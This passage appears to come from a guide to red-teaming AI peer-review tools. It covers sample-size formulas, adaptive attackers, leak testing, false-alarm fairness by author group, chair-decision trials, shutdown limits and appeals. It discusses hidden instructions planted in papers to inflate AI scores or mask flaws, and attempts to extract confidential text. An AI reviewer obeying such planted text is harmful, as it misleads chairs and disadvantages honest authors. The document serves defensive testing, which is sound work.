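Each paper provides one paired difference, its average score with the attack minus its average clean score. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, the number of papers needed to detect an average shift of δ is about:

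n = ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ δ)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none (the significance level), and the 1.28 sets a 90% chance of detecting a shift of size δ if it exists (the power). For a shift of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1, the result is (3.24 ÷ 0.3)², or about 117 papers. The table lists the number for other values.

| Average shift to detect | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
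|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 263 | 1,051 | 2,365 |
| 0.3 points | 30 | 117 | 263 |
| 0.5 points | 11 | 43 | 95 |

A small pilot should come first, because the standard deviation can be much larger than 1. For the MLR system in *Beyond Imitation*, it was 2.46. With a standard deviation that large, detecting a 0.3-point shift would take about 700 papers.

Reviewing the same papers more times barely reduces the number of papers needed. Suppose the standard deviation of the score change is 1 point when the tool reviews each version three times, and repeated scores for one version vary by 0.28 points, the highest figure for Yang and colleagues' models. Ten reviews of each version would reduce the number of papers needed only from 117 to about 113. Most of the variation arises because the attack changes some papers' scores more than others, and extra reviews don't remove that variation.

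Testing many attacks requires more papers. With ten independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40%, even if no attack works. Lowering the level for each test to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5% but raises the number of papers needed to about 186.

Borderline papers need their own sample because a small shift in score can push them over the threshold. If 15% of papers were borderline, a random sample of 117 would contain only about 18 of them. A weak average effect across the whole sample could then hide many changed recommendations. Testers should pick borderline papers using human scores or a separate set of AI reviews, to avoid selecting papers whose clean scores were low by chance. With 117 borderline papers, they could measure a decision flip rate of 20% to within about 7 percentage points.

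Testing for leaks requires far more attempts. If none of 117 attempts reveals confidential text, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 500 papers at a conference with 20,000 submissions. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak. Software can generate most of these attempts.

### Attackers who learn, and models that change

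Fixed attacks can show whether an old weakness has returned, but they make a tool look safer than it is against authors who adapt. Some testers who didn't build the tool should therefore see its output, know its defences and revise their attacks within a fixed number of attempts. They can develop attacks on one set of papers, but the reported result must come from new papers and new reviews, because some attacks will have scored well on the first set by chance.

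Comparing attackers with different knowledge shows which protections matter. One group could work with only public information and a similar commercial model, and another with the real prompt and filters. If only the second group succeeds, secrecy gives some protection, at least until the prompt leaks.

If reviewers can choose their own prompts, the test should also include several. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) used three configurations, ranging from no reviewing instructions to detailed ones.

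Organisers should repeat the tests after every change to the model, prompt, filter or file converter. A company can also change a hosted model without renaming it, so Kim and colleagues date the results in HALLMARK, their benchmark for citation checkers, and warn that later runs may differ. Organisers can run a short set of tests after each update and at regular intervals, then the full set if any result changes noticeably.

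Failed requests can distort comparisons of a tool's error rates. DeepSeek-R1's false-flag rate on HALLMARK was 62% on one set of references and 32% on another. On the second set, 180 of the 831 requests failed and were not counted, so the lower rate may partly reflect which requests succeeded. Testers should rerun failed requests and report how many remain.

### False alarms by author group

A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate can still be unfair to some authors, as PhantomLint's false alarms over non-English characters suggest. Organisers should compare false-alarm rates by first language, field, country and type of institution. They can collect this information from authors who volunteer it and keep it from reviewers and chairs.

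False-alarm rates are hard to compare between small groups of authors. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3% with 90% power takes about 1,000 honest papers in each group. A conference may need to combine several years of data, or test public papers by authors from different groups, before it can say that the rates are similar.

Review scores also need to be checked for bias. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions and penalised cautious writing. Testers can swap the affiliations on otherwise identical papers, and write the same claims in cautious and confident language. Anonymising papers would address the prestige bias but not the penalty for cautious writing, which might lower the scores of authors whose field or training favours careful claims.

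### Whether people decide differently

The most important test is whether a manipulated AI review changes a human decision. To test this, the organisers give experienced chairs past papers with their human reviews, and randomly add a clean AI review, a manipulated one or none to each paper. No chair should see two versions of the same paper. The organisers should tell the chairs that the study concerns AI and that some details will be revealed only afterwards, but they should not warn them specifically about attacks, because that would make the chairs unusually careful.

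*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* also recommends measuring anchoring (how strongly an early opinion influences later judgement), workload and how people resolve disagreements. Testers could ask one group of chairs for a provisional decision before showing them the AI review, then record any change. A second group could see the AI review first. Comparing the two groups would show whether deciding first protects chairs from anchoring.

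Measuring an effect on decisions requires a larger sample than measuring an effect on scores. To detect a rise in acceptances from 25% to 35%, the trial needs about 440 decisions in each group, and more if each chair decides many papers. That could be too many for one conference, but several could run the trial together. A smaller trial can still reveal a large effect, but finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the workflow is safe.

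The existing experiments don't test how a review workflow handles attacks. The NeurIPS 2026 experiment compares the quality of reviews written with and without an LLM. EMNLP 2026 showed AI reviews only to authors and kept the reviews out of decisions. This made it safe to measure their accuracy but could not reveal whether chairs would rely on them too much.

### Launch, limited use and shutdown

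Organisers should set their limits before they see the results, and someone who didn't build the tool should decide whether it passed. The table lists suggested limits for a tool that provides one of four scores. These are starting points because no accepted standard exists.

| Measure | Launch | Limited use | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shift from the strongest attack | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 0.3 points, including for borderline papers | Above the limit: remove scores and keep the output from chairs | An attack on a live paper affects a recommendation |
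| Damaged papers | Scores fall, and attacks don't hide the damage | Attacks hide the damage: offer private feedback to authors only | Routine checks show that the tool no longer finds known flaws |
| Confidential text | No leak in about 3,000 attempts | Too few attempts: use public papers only | Any confirmed leak |
| False alarms | People can check every flag in time, and no group has a clearly higher rate | Flags go to authors as advice, without penalties | Unchecked flags could affect decisions |
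| Human decisions | The chair trial rules out a change larger than the organisers' limit | Trial too small: chairs record their own view first | Chairs are adopting AI output without checking it |
| System version | Identical to the tested version | Minor change: run the short tests first | Untested change during reviewing |

The first condition uses the confidence interval because an average shift near zero could be due to chance. With 117 papers and a standard deviation of 1, the interval extends about 0.18 points either side of the measured average. A measured shift of 0.10 would pass, but one of 0.15 would not. A tool with no real shift would have about a 90% chance of passing.

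A rise of 0.3 points in one of four scores adds 0.075 to the average. In Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions, that would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 56%. Some organisers will consider this too much. The limit should be lower if the AI score alone decides which papers get a full review.

Yang and colleagues argue that a tool whose judgements change too much with a paper's presentation should not influence acceptance. They suggest redesigning the tool to judge soundness from the methods, experiments and results before it assesses the writing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposes a more limited first use, in which AI checks human reviews for unsupported criticisms, omissions and ratings that don't match the reasons given. Both ideas need testing too. For example, a reviewer could write a report designed to satisfy the checker.

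The organisers should name a person with the authority to shut down the AI tool and have enough human reviewers to finish the work without it. After a shutdown, they should use the logs to find affected papers, withdraw the AI output, and ask a chair who hasn't seen it to reconsider any decision it might have influenced. They should rehearse these steps before the conference, because a chair who discovers in the final week that nobody can replace the AI reviews will be under pressure to leave the tool running.

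### Reporting and appeals

Reviewers, authors and chairs need one confidential address for reporting suspicious text or output. A reviewer who finds a hidden instruction should report it before changing the paper's score, in case the organisers planted it as a marker. Staff should reply within a few days. If the conference uses markers, the staff who answer reports need to know what the markers look like.

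When organisers suspect an author, they should send the author the extracted text, its location in the file and an explanation of how the tool found it. The author should have time to respond, and someone who took no part in the finding should decide the appeal before paper decisions become final. If the conference has already rejected the paper, a successful appeal must return it to review, with either a new AI report or none.

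Authors who haven't been accused of anything also need a way to challenge an AI review. They may notice that the review describes another paper or repeats a false claim from a web page. The organisers can then rerun the review from a clean file and tell the chair if the results differ substantially.

Outside researchers may find weaknesses that the organisers missed. The organisers can publish a policy of not punishing researchers who report a weakness privately, avoid live submissions and allow time for a repair. After the conference, the organisers should publish the number of reports, confirmed attacks and successful appeals. They should also publish false alarms by author group where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy.
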